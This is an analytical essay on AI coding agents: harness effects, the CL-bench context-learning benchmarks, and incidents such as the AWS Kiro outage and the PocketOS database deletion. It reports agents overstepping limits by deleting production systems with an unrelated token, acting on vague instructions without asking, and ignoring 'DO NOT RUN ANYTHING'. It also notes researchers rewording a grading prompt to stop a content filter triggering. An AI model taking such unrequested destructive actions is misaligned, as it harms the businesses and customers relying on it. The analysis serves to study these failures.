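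These results seem to conflict with *When Agents Fail*, where changing the harness greatly changed MiniMax M3's score on long planning tasks. One likely reason is that software repairs often fit easily in a large context window, so they need little context management. Even so, mini-SWE-agent exceeded the context window on 11 of the 45 hard tasks with a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, though the other harnesses also failed most of those tasks. *PolyWorkBench* (2026), which tests long multilingual workflows, also reports a large harness effect for Claude Opus 4.8, which succeeded on 92.3% of tasks in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, but GLM-5.1's success rate varied by less than one point across four harnesses.

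Another reason is that some models work badly with some harnesses. Qwen3.8-27B did 8 to 9 points worse in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses on the larger set of repairs. This was probably because Claude Code prompted the model to continue when a reply reached the maximum length, but OpenCode didn't. Of the 34 OpenCode runs that ended at that limit, 33 failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode was the best of the three on the hard tasks, 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent.

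It isn't clear which models depend most on their harness. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites a finding from *Harness-Bench* (2026) that weaker models are more sensitive to it, but the Opus result shows that strong models can be too. Cost is a more consistent reason to care about the choice of harness. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much per task as the cheapest, without a detectable gain in success. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 57.8% in a harness that used 3.9 million input tokens and 52.1% in one that used 256.9 million.

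### Context that does raise success rates

Context helps most when it contains something the agent needs and can't easily find or work out, as with the rewritten task descriptions and the skills in SkillsBench. Across 18 pairings of model and harness, those skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every pairing improved. The gain was 28.8 percentage points in natural science but 11.6 in software engineering, probably because models already know more about ordinary programming than about topics such as laboratory data.

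Li and colleagues looked at the ten tasks that gained the most and found that the useful skills contained ready-made scripts with sensible settings, notes on the quirks of particular data sources, and exact output format requirements. When agents had to write their own skills before starting, they did 8 to 12 points worse than with no skills. Some of these skills contained mistakes stated with confidence, and in other cases the agent never opened what it had written. Written guidance is therefore not enough by itself, and much of the benefit seems to come from expertise the model didn't have.

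The average gain of 16.6 points is probably higher than a company should expect. When choosing tasks for the benchmark, Li and colleagues rejected those on which skills made no measurable difference. They also gave agents the right skills for each task. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that performance drops substantially when agents have to choose which skills to load from a set that includes irrelevant ones.

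The largest improvements come from fitting the whole harness to one kind of job. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, did this for three small, cheap models on seven business tasks, such as approving budgets and auditing attendance records. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, improved each harness in a loop:

1. The small model attempts a batch of practice cases.
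2. Gemini reads the records of the failures and works out what went wrong.
3. It changes the harness, for example by adding instructions, removing tools or blocking a repeated action.
4. The small model tries the cases again, and the change survives only if the results improve.

The researchers then tested the finished harness on new cases. Gemma, the best of the small models, raised its average score from 31.4% to 80.2%. Gemini itself scored 89.7% with an ordinary harness, at about 25 times the cost per case. On one task, finding anomalies in sensor data, Gemma went from 5.0% to 99.4%. Its new harness included an explanation of the database's table names, cut more than 40 tools down to seven, and added a simpler tool for querying the data.

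Adapting the harness raised the weakest model, Ministral, only from 9.5% to 25.0%, and the model still scored zero on two tasks, so instructions couldn't make up for everything it lacked. A fixed harness suits repetitive work best. When Yang and colleagues increased the number of different procedures within a task, the success rate with the adapted harnesses fell from 89.1% to 68.0%.

The budget task shows why these results don't settle whether the model or its instructions caused a failure. Gemma succeeded on 75.0% of cases with the ordinary harness and 98.3% with the adapted one, which gave it a step-by-step plan. Gemini succeeded on 97.3% with the ordinary harness and without a plan. Either the plan or a better model would therefore have prevented many of Gemma's failures. The plan itself depended on the better model, because Gemini wrote it after studying Gemma's mistakes.

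## Learning new rules from supplied documents

If an agent fails when it lacks a document or instruction it needs, the failure is weak evidence about its ability. CL-bench, a benchmark that the Chinese company Tencent and Fudan University released in February 2026, rules out missing information as an explanation by putting everything a task requires into the model's input. The best model at release solved only 23.7% of the tasks. A later study found that the model could list most of the rules it had to follow, at least roughly, when asked, but listing them first raised its success rate by less than four percentage points.

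### The documents, the tasks and the scoring

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test "context learning", their term for picking up new knowledge from the input and applying it. Experts wrote 500 contexts, each a set of documents such as the laws of an invented country, the rules of a new game, a product manual or a table of experimental data. Some of the material is fictional, some alters real facts, and some is too obscure or recent for models to know well. The average input is 10,400 tokens, or very roughly 8,000 words. When the researchers removed the documents from 1,000 of the tasks, GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9% of them, so models can't rely on what they learned in training.

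The contexts come with 1,899 tasks. In one, the context is the manual for software that controls delivery drones. The user wants drone D-998 to take hazardous material to Sector 4 in gusting wind, and tells the model to bypass the safety checks with a command called force_launch_override(). The manual contains no such command, and it requires a request for airspace clearance. The model also has standing instructions to refuse unsafe requests and offer a safe alternative that uses only commands from the manual. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused the override. But its alternative left out the airspace request and didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination, so it met two of the task's four requirements.

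It got no credit for those two. Each task has a checklist of yes-or-no requirements, 16.6 on average, and a model solves the task only if it meets all of them. GPT-5.1 marks the answers. People checked a sample of 100 answers and found that its marking was over 90% accurate.

Some of the checklists are very strict. In one task, the model had to find the angle at which an electron entered a magnetic field. GPT-5.2 showed its working and got the right answer, 27.0°, but failed because it hadn't justified its assumption about the field's direction or stated the units of the data. In another, the model had to identify a corporation mentioned repeatedly in an Ontario regulation on lifts. The checklist requires the corporation's exact name but rules out any name that the supplied text doesn't support. These requirements are hard to satisfy together because the text never defines the corporation.

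### Scores so far

GPT-5.1 scored 23.7%, the best of ten models at release, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%. The average was 17.2%. The newer GPT-5.2 scored only 18.1%. Dou and colleagues found that it often failed to follow long chains of cause and effect and broke rules that the documents stated explicitly.

Few later scores are available. In June 2026, LLM Stats' *CL-bench* page listed one model, MiniMax M3, with 20.5%. In October, *Ask Before You Answer* (2026) still gave 28.1% as the best reported result, from GPT-5.1 with extra steps added around it. None of these figures covers GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which may do much better. Small differences between research groups' scores may not mean much. Wu, Xiao and colleagues report in *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) that the official marking prompt triggered OpenAI's content filter so often that they had to change the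 prompt's brackets, which could have affected the marks.

Dou and colleagues didn't test people because, they explain, the experts who wrote the documents would have an unfair advantage, and other people might lack the background to understand them. A human score would help a lot, because all-or-nothing marking can give even a careful person a low score. Someone who met each requirement 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, would complete only 43% of tasks with the average 16.6 requirements (0.95^16.6).

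### Everyday records

*CL-bench Life* (2026), a companion benchmark from the same institutions, replaces manuals and rulebooks with group chats, personal notes, bank statements and exercise logs. In one of its 405 tasks, the model reads a long chat about a book club dinner and must work out the final date, the venue and who is coming. The April 2026 results cover ten models, with no human scores for comparison. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 19.3%, and the average across models was 13.8%.

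Most of GPT-5.4's answers were partly right. It would have passed about 77% of the tasks if passing meant meeting only 60% of a task's requirements. The strict score is still meaningful, though, because an assistant can get most of a dinner plan right and still send someone to the wrong restaurant.

Casper advises companies to record meetings and decisions so that agents have the context they need. These results show that recording meetings is not enough by itself, at least with the models of early 2026. GPT-5.4 solved 30.4% of the tasks based on group conversations and meeting transcripts, one of its two best results among nine kinds of record, but it failed more than two-thirds of them even though it was given the whole conversation. In one Slack channel, Gemini 3.1 Pro mistook Alice for the senior person because she had created the channel and written its rules, although Clara made the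 final decisions. A transcript seldom states who is in charge, so the model has to infer it from how people behave.

Length explains only part of the difficulty. On CL-bench, most models solved 25% to 35% of tasks with the shortest contexts and 5% to 10% of those with contexts over 32,000 tokens. On *CL-bench Life*, however, GPT-5.4 did best on contexts over 32,000 tokens, where it solved 23.1% of tasks. It mainly had trouble using what it had read. It misread information or combined it wrongly in 79.7% of its failed answers and left relevant information out of 36.0%, and many answers had both problems.

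### Why the failures cluster

*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines failures on the original CL-bench. In its tests, GPT-5.1 met 76.0% of the individual requirements but solved only 22.6% of the tasks.

The gap between those figures looks large, but independent mistakes would have made it larger. If a model had a 76% chance of meeting each requirement, whatever happened with the others, its chance of meeting all 16.6 in an average task would be:

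0.76^16.6 ≈ 0.01, or about 1%

Some tasks have far fewer requirements than others, which slightly raises the share of tasks we would expect to be solved if mistakes were independent. If half the tasks had 8 requirements and half had 25, that share would be about 6%. This is well below the actual 22.6%, so the failures must cluster, with many on some tasks and none on others.

In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, the model has to plan the assembly of a machine part in the 12 steps that the documents prescribe. GPT-5.1 wrote a detailed and mostly correct plan but added a step for positioning a spacer, which gave the later steps the wrong numbers. That broke several requirements on the checklist, including that fastening be step 7 and a spin test by hand be step 8. The plan met 10 of the 19 requirements.

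In Zhong and colleagues' own figures, GPT-5.1 missed exactly one requirement in only 281 tasks, 19% of its failures. Overall, it missed 24% of about 31,600 requirements, or roughly 7,600, across about 1,470 failed tasks, an average of about five per failed task. These figures don't support the paper's description of most of the failures as near-misses.

### Rules that the question leaves out

Models may score poorly because they can't find the relevant passages in long documents. Zhong and colleagues tried twelve existing methods, including searching the documents for passages, condensing them into summaries, and having the model criticise and revise its draft. The best method raised the score by less than one point, to 23.3%, and the worst scored 19.0%.

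The scores may come from a single run of each method on 300 tasks, which would make this evidence weaker than it looks. The paper describes three runs on the full set, but all twelve scores are whole multiples of a third of a point, as they would be after one run on 300 tasks. With that many tasks, chance could easily move a score by a few points. The results make a large benefit from these methods unlikely but can't rule out a small one.

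Zhong and colleagues then divided the requirements into two kinds. Content requirements concern what the answer states, and specification requirements concern the form or procedure it must follow. For example, the documents might describe a system for recording events, and the user might ask the model to log any anomalies. The model meets a content requirement if it notices that an event is missing, and a specification requirement if it records the gap with the exact label the documents prescribe, Sequence_Gap_Warning. An answer that reports the gap in other words has the right content but still fails.

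Of all the requirements, 55.4% were about specification, 22.6% were about content, and 22.0% were too ambiguous to classify. A reader could infer only 23.3% of the specification requirements from the user's question, but 95.5% of them were traceable to the task or its documents, and the documents stated most of those outright. Another 4.1% were worded too briefly to judge, and only 0.4%, or 70 requirements, had no basis in the task or its documents. Because one missed requirement fails a task, those 70 could cause failures in at most 70 of the 1,899 tasks.

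Zhong and colleagues conclude that picking up these local rules is a key bottleneck, and the rules do account for most of the missed requirements that could be classified. But GPT-5.1 wasn't especially bad at them. It met 76.7% of the specification requirements and 73.4% of the content requirements. It missed more specification requirements mainly because the checklists contain more than twice as many of them as content requirements.

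### Listing the requirements first

To test their explanation, Zhong and colleagues built a harness that makes the model write down the rules before it answers. The harness calls the same model four times.

1. The model reads the documents and the question, and lists what a valid answer must satisfy. It doesn't see the official checklist.
2. It writes an answer with the list in front of it.
3. It checks the answer against each item on the list.
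4. It repairs whatever the check found wrong.

| Method | Requirements met | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 alone | 76.0% | 22.6% |
| With a list first | 79.1% | 26.1% |
| With a list, check and repair | 81.1% | 28.1% |

The full procedure also raised Gemini 3 Pro from 16.1% to 22.3% and the smaller Qwen3.5-27B from 14.1% to 19.4%. The procedure uses almost five times as many tokens as a direct answer, but the extra computing doesn't explain the gain, because a majority vote among several answers used slightly more tokens and reached only 24.1%. A list from a different task lowered the score to 19.8%, and making the list after the first draft gave 23.7%. The model evidently needs the right rules while deciding how to build the answer.

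For example, the documents for one task include a formula for how well a rowing crew keeps time. The score starts at 100 and drops by half the average timing error in milliseconds, 0.3 times the average variation, and 5 for each rower who is badly out of time. Poor timing slows the crew only when the score is below 90. On its own, GPT-5.1 reported a score of 87, without showing the formula, and estimated that the crew would lose 3.2 seconds in a race. After listing the rules, with the same formula in its input, it calculated 100 − 15.9 × 0.5 − 1.3 × 0.3 − 0 = 91.7 and correctly reported no loss.

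According to Zhong and colleagues, the lists recovered 94.4% of the specification requirements. This figure is generous because it counts partial matches. The lists fully stated 62.5% of the requirements and partly stated another 31.9%. In the event-log example, a list that includes "log all sequence gaps" but not the exact label counts as a partial match, and an answer based on it could easily fail. The model also had help from ten examples, which it saw before making each list. They were based on the checklists of other tasks and showed it the kind of detail the markers wanted. Without the examples, the full procedure solved 26.7% of the tasks instead of 28.1%.

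### Finding a requirement and obeying it

A model can miss a requirement because it didn't notice the rule or because it noticed the rule but didn't follow it. Zhong and colleagues report that the model had listed 83% of the requirements that were still unmet after the full procedure. They conclude that following rules is now a bigger problem than finding them.

The 83% includes partial matches, so it overstates how often the model knew exactly what to do. The paper's other figures can be used to separate partial matches from exact ones. The last column of the table shows each row's percentage of all remaining failures, calculated from the row's share of requirements and the model's failure rate on them. It excludes requirements that were too ambiguous to classify.

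| What the model's list did with the requirement | Share of requirements | Met in the final answer | Share of remaining failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated it fully | 60.8% | 88.8% | 37% |
| Stated it partly | 33.4% | 75.2% | 46% |
| Left it out | 5.3% | 48.7% | 15% |
| Contradicted it | 0.5% | 25.4% | 2% |

Only the 37% are clearly failures to obey the rule, and the 15% are clearly failures to find it. The 46% could be either, since the missing detail may have been what the answer got wrong. Failure to obey is therefore a serious problem, but better lists might help more than you would expect from the 83%.

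Even with a perfect list of requirements, the model would probably still fail many tasks. It met 88.8% of the requirements that its list stated fully. If it met every requirement at that rate, and its mistakes were independent, it would complete about 14% of tasks with 16.6 requirements. The real figure would be higher because failures cluster. However, the 88.8% rate may overstate how much a complete list would help, because rules that are easy to notice may also be easy to follow.

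### Why neither explanation fits well

The CL-bench results count partly against both sides of the dispute. If capability means what a model can do when it has the information a task needs, these failures show a lack of capability, because the documents supply that information. But GPT-5.1's score rose from 22.6% to 28.1% with the same weights, after changes to its instructions and harness that added no facts about the task. The model therefore already had part of the ability but didn't use it reliably without those changes.

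Someone on Casper's side could reply that the question specified the task poorly because it left out most of the rules about form and procedure. But to include those rules, the user would have to read the manual and copy out every rule that applied, which is much of the work the user wanted to hand over. A manager who gives a new employee a manual and a one-line request expects the employee to follow the manual. It is reasonable to expect the same of a model that has the manual in its input.

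In CL-bench, a more careful reader could find nearly all the rules in the supplied documents, and a better model should be able to do so without anyone rewriting the question. This differs from the example of the two companies with identical files and different boards, where intelligence couldn't help.

The small size of the improvement also suggests that the models are held back by ability. Before the full procedure was applied, 77.4% of tasks failed. The procedure raised the success rate by 5.6 points, which removed about 7% of those failures. Forgetting to look for the rules may be a habit that one extra instruction can change, but most of the failures remained after the instruction was added. Some of those may come from unreasonable checklists, though how many is unknown without human scores. The rest come from models that had the rules but either didn't fully understand them or didn't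 apply them.

Researchers are trying to fix this in the harness and in the model. The system in *Compile, Don't Memorize* (2026) turns the documents into explicit rules and small programs that check the answer, then corrects whatever the programs flag. A program can verify an exact label or the order of 12 steps more reliably than a model rereading its own work, but only if the model has extracted the right rule. Wu and colleagues instead train models on altered public documents, so that the models have to rely on the supplied text instead of memory. If this kind of training works, users won't need to ask for a list of rules.

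## Two deleted production systems and who was blamed

Missing a rule lowers a model's score on a benchmark, but an agent working on a company's live systems can do real damage, and people then argue about who is responsible. In December 2025, an agent was involved in an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. In April 2026, another agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a small software company. Both systems were in production, meaning customers were using them.

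### The AWS outage

The main account is the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, which cites four people familiar with the matter. AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes to a system. Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption.

Amazon confirmed the interruption in a public reply. It said that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers contacted the company about it. The reply doesn't mention what Kiro did, so the claim that Kiro chose to delete the environment depends on the newspaper's sources. Neither Amazon nor the newspaper has published the engineers' instructions to Kiro.

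The dispute is mainly about the cause. Amazon blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Employees told the newspaper that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the person operating them, and that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, which is normally required.

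Kiro was able to delete the environment because it had broad permissions, but that doesn't explain why nobody stopped it. Amazon said that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action. Either someone had turned those requests off or the engineer approved the deletion, perhaps without understanding what it would do. An engineer who approved a clearly described plan would bear much more of the blame than one who never saw it.

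Amazon's point about other tools is true but leaves out how likely each tool is to cause an accident. Suppose engineers with overly broad permissions wrongly delete a live system once in 10,000 changes, and an agent with the same permissions does so once in 1,000. The permissions are equally faulty, but handing the work to the agent makes accidents ten times as common. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures.

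The two sides also disagree about a second incident. Three employees told the Financial Times that an earlier outage had involved Amazon Q Developer, an older coding assistant. Amazon told the newspaper that this incident hadn't affected a "customer facing AWS service", then publicly called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second incident had happened elsewhere in Amazon, outside AWS, although a senior AWS employee had spoken of "at least two production outages".

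After the December outage, Amazon introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production systems. In March 2026, its retail website had several outages in a week. Amazon said that only one involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that a tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. This is a clearer example of bad context than the Kiro outage, since a new employee reading the same page could easily have made the same mistake. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that a senior executive planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools.

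### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes what happened on 24 April 2026. The company was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model.

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it found a credential that didn't match.
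2. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at the company's cloud provider, Railway.
3. It looked for an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway a single command to delete the volume, and Railway's system did so without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds, and the backups seemed to have gone too.

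Railway confirms the last two steps. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, its employee Abdelwahab writes that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. The evidence for the first two steps is Crane's account, and Crane didn't publish the exact instructions.

The newest backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Two days later Railway recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable.

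Crane called the accident "a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure". He criticised Cursor for advertising protection against destructive commands while relying on written instructions that the model could ignore. He thought Railway's failures were arguably worse, because it required no confirmation for deletions, issued tokens with too many permissions and stored backups in the same volume as the data. He left the question of the model's responsibility for a later article.

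He stressed that PocketOS had used the best model available, to answer anyone who might tell him to buy a better one. That is a fair defence of his choice, but a lack of ability could still have been the problem, because even the best model of April 2026 may not have been good enough to work unsupervised near live data.

Crane wrote little about his own company's part in the accident. PocketOS had left a powerful token in a file the agent could read, and had no recent backup with another provider. Crane said nobody at the company knew the token could delete volumes, and claimed that every Railway token has full access. Abdelwahab disputes that claim, writing that Railway also offered tokens limited to one project or environment, although he admits that the set-up process didn't make the right choice obvious.

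A token limited to staging would have prevented the accident, but PocketOS needed this one to manage domains, probably including those of its live service. Abdelwahab doesn't mention a token limited to managing domains, so a narrower token for the live system might still have let the agent delete its database.

### What the agent's "confession" is worth

When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked, and had "violated every principle I was given". Crane presented this as the agent's admission "on the record", but it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion.

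Some of the confession is easy to check against the session record, which should show whether the agent read Railway's documentation, looked up which environments used the volume or asked anyone first. On those points, the confession adds no evidence beyond the record.

The claim that it guessed is harder to check. To explain an earlier action, a model can only reread the text of the session and write a likely explanation. Another model given the same text could write a similar one. If the session includes the reasoning the model wrote before the deletion, the explanation may be accurate, but that earlier reasoning is better evidence. A model trained to be agreeable would also probably accept the blame if questioned by a user who had just lost a database, whatever had led to the deletion.

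In its confession, the agent also overstates which rules it broke. It quotes a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is a program that tracks changes to code, and the agent deleted the volume through Railway's API, so the rule didn't literally apply. A sensible reader would extend it to other irreversible actions, as the agent did afterwards. That shows the model could apply the principle when asked, but not that it had considered it before acting. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* also advised readers to be cautious about details from the chatbot.

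An experiment would provide much better evidence. Engineers could copy the staging environment, using a harmless token and a dummy volume, and run the same task 100 times. They could then reword the rule to cover every irreversible action, or change the model, and run the task another 100 times. If the agent deleted the volume in 20 runs with the old rule and in one with the new rule, the wording would explain most of the risk. Nobody appears to have published a test like this for either accident.

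### What a competent engineer would have done

Several things had to go wrong for each accident to happen.

| Condition | AWS | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The engineer had broader permissions than Amazon expected, and Kiro shared them | The agent could read a file containing a token for the whole account |
| Instructions | Unpublished | A routine staging task, with no request to delete anything |
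| Agent's choice | To delete and recreate the environment, according to the Financial Times | To use the token and delete a volume without checking or asking |
| Confirmation | No second person had to approve the change | Railway's API deleted volumes immediately |

At PocketOS, a token with narrower permissions, a question to the user or a delay before deletion could each have prevented the loss, so the lack of any one of them can look like the whole explanation.

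Sources classify the accident differently. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* (2026) has a machine-generated label, "Lack of capability or robustness". The OECD's AI-generated entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), attributes the harm to the agent's autonomous decision. *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, the study of incomplete instructions for administering software, attributes it to an instruction that didn't enforce the restriction to the staging environment.

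The last of these is the least convincing. A competent engineer working in staging wouldn't need to be told to leave the production database alone. If a credential didn't match, the engineer would probably have asked for the right one. Most engineers would also know they need permission to use a token they found in an unrelated file.

Choosing the wrong volume is a more ordinary mistake. Another Railway customer reported making it eleven days earlier with the same API command (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). Two volumes were attached at the same place, which stopped the database from starting, so the customer chose one to delete and deleted the one with the production data. The post doesn't mention an agent, so a person probably made the mistake. That customer had a good reason to delete a volume and the authority to do it. The PocketOS agent had neither, so its main failure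 was deciding to delete anything at all.

Kiro is harder to judge. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) describes its action as a teardown-and-replace using CloudFormation, an AWS service that builds systems from written templates. Engineers often rebuild test systems this way. With a live system, a competent engineer would expect customers to lose access during the rebuild and would check whether that was acceptable. But if someone had told Kiro to rebuild the system, or had approved its plan, Kiro did what it was told. The case against the agent is therefore stronger at PocketOS than at AWS.

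### Testing vague instructions in a controlled setting

Neither accident shows how often agents make choices like these. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* measures something close to it with UnderSpecBench, a set of 69 kinds of task such as deleting old branches of code, restarting a service and silencing an alert. The researchers based each one on a documented incident, a security flaw or the known behaviour of a tool. They kept the system and the correct action the same, and varied the instruction in three ways:

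- how clearly it states what the user wants done (four levels)
- how precisely it identifies the object to act on (four levels)
- whether a mistake would stay contained or would affect a shared or production system (two levels)

That gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task, or 2,208 in total. A program compares the system before and after each run to check whether the agent did what the user intended, changed the wrong object, or did more than the task required. The last two can happen in the same run.

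How precisely the instruction named the object mattered most. The table compares instructions that name the object exactly with the vaguest ones, which use phrases like "the old one" that could refer to several objects.

| | Object named exactly | Vaguest description |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | 70.9% of runs | 59.5% of runs |
| Correct, with nothing extra | 67.9% of runs with action | 8.6% of runs with action |
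| Changed a wrong object | 9.6% of runs with action | 75.1% of runs with action |
| Did more than required | 31.4% of runs with action | 87.0% of runs with action |

Across all runs, including those in which agents did nothing, correct results fell from about 48% to 5%, and harmful or excessive actions rose from about 23% to 54%.

The fall in correct results is weak evidence about the agents' ability, because nobody can reliably tell which of three old branches "the old one" means. It is fairer to hold the agents responsible for acting without asking. They could see all three branches, and an engineer who saw them would normally ask before deleting one.

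The agents were also almost as likely to act when a mistake could do more damage. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the instruction described a contained system and in 64.0% when it described a shared or production system. This supports Abdelwahab's claim that agents have no real sense of "blast radius", the engineers' term for how far damage can spread. AM-Bench's results on unstated restrictions also support the claim, though less clearly.

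The paper's abstract says that agents overstepped a boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, but this counts only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. The tests covered only Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4, with confirmation requests turned off, so they don't show how often Opus 4.6 or the best models of December 2026 would overstep. The users in these tests always wanted some action, whereas nobody at PocketOS had asked for a deletion.

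The researchers recommend naming the exact object in the instruction and keeping a person involved when an agent works on shared systems. But that person may not be much of a safeguard, because someone who approves almost everything can easily approve a dangerous command out of habit. The paper cites Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests, though most of those requests may well be harmless. Railway's main remedy is a delay that doesn't depend on anyone's attention at the time. Its API now waits 48 hours before making a deletion permanent, as its dashboard already did.

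Stricter wording can fail too. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A member of the Cursor team blamed a bug in the mode that is supposed to restrict the agent's actions. So the harness failed to enforce the restriction, and the model also did not follow a clear instruction.

### Accidents later in 2026

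Antipov reports that in July 2026 a newer model, Claude Opus 5, wiped the live database of a personal website. A developer had connected the model directly to the database and allowed it to run commands and fix problems. The agent used a tool called Prisma to compare two versions of the database's structure. Prisma needs a disposable "shadow" database for this, which it erases first, and the agent gave it the live database. All 22 tables lost their contents, and backups restored only part of the data.

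This accident is better evidence of a lack of ability than the AWS outage is. The developer had authorised this kind of work, and the agent made a technical mistake that someone who knew Prisma well would have avoided. A separate test database would also have prevented the loss. The agent then stopped, checked the damage, told the developer that the database was gone and accepted the blame, although Abdelwahab writes that agents tend to keep going after a mistake.

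Reports of other accidents give less detail. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* says Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes this to junctions, which are folders that point to other folders, so deleting what looks like a temporary folder can erase files stored elsewhere. In October, Landymore's (2026) *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* reported the loss of the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* adds that the agent had access to the production server.

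News reports like these can't show whether agents cause such accidents more often than people do, because sessions in which nothing goes wrong aren't reported. People also deleted live databases before agents existed. In 2017, an engineer at the software company GitLab deleted its production database by hand, which is one of the incidents behind UnderSpecBench.

### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

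An agent can cause an accident without being to blame for it, as a faulty brake can. If the Financial Times' account is right, Kiro's choice was one cause of the AWS outage and the misconfigured permissions were another. Amazon called the outage "user error, not AI error," but it could have been both.

Moral responsibility usually requires someone who could understand the risk, could have acted differently and can answer for the result. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model could ever meet those conditions. Blaming the agent also has little practical effect, because it won't remember the accident in its next session unless someone records it. Its developers can change how it behaves, so it makes more sense to ask which people and companies knew about the danger and could easily have removed it.

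By that standard, Railway bears much of the blame. Its documentation stated that deletions through the API were permanent, and one of its employees had explained this to antjanlaban after the earlier loss. Railway then added the 48-hour delay within days of the PocketOS accident, which suggests that the fix wasn't especially difficult. PocketOS shares some of the blame for storing a token without finding out what it could do. Cursor does too if it advertised protection that it didn't provide. Anthropic's share depends partly on whether it knew that the model tended to take such actions and what it told customers about this. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

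Amazon attributes the AWS outage to a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) but doesn't identify who configured it. Its phrase "user error" seems to blame the engineer, who may have done nothing unusual if another team set up the role. Quinn accuses Amazon of protecting its product's reputation at the expense of its engineers. The accusation is somewhat persuasive, because Amazon had set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week and made peer review mandatory only after the outage. But even if Amazon treated its engineers unfairly, it could still be right that Kiro didn't make a mistake.

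Legal responsibility depends on the contracts and on whether each company took reasonable care. An agent can't be sued, because the law doesn't treat it as a person. PocketOS may owe its customers compensation under its own contracts even if its suppliers caused the loss, and could then try to recover the money from Cursor or Railway. Software contracts often limit such claims. Crane wrote that PocketOS had contacted lawyers, but no lawsuit or ruling over either accident appears to be public. Railway's recovery of the data probably reduced any compensation PocketOS could claim, but it doesn't change whether the companies took reasonable care beforehand.

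## Paid work and knowledge nobody wrote down

*Model intelligence is no longer the constraint for automation* claims that agents struggle with everyday work because the people who assign it leave out requirements and background. If so, agents should do well on professional work that comes with a full brief. In one test of such work, models now match professionals on many office documents, but in another, agents still fail most freelance projects.

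Both tests leave out most tacit knowledge, the unwritten things people know from doing a job. Evidence about this knowledge comes mainly from studies of programmers and from tests in which an agent does a long series of related tasks.

### Office tasks with a full brief

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built from the work of professionals in 44 occupations. The professionals, who had 14 years' experience on average, wrote 1,320 tasks and supplied their own finished work for each. A typical task takes a person about seven hours. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives the example of an account manager at a medical equipment maker who has to prepare a quote for a client. The agent gets the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, and has to look up the relevant World Health Organization standards.

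Other experts in the same occupation compare the model's work with the professional's without being told which is which. In the first results, which covered 220 of the tasks, they rated Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as the professional's 47.6% of the time, the best rate of the seven models. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%. The experts preferred its work in 60% of comparisons, preferred the professional's in 26%, and rated the two equal in 14%.

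This fits the essay's claim fairly well. The prompts contain the full context of each task, and Patwardhan and colleagues excluded work that depends on extensive tacit knowledge or on talking to other people. If models perform this well once an expert has written everything down, much of the trouble companies have with agents could come from not writing enough down.

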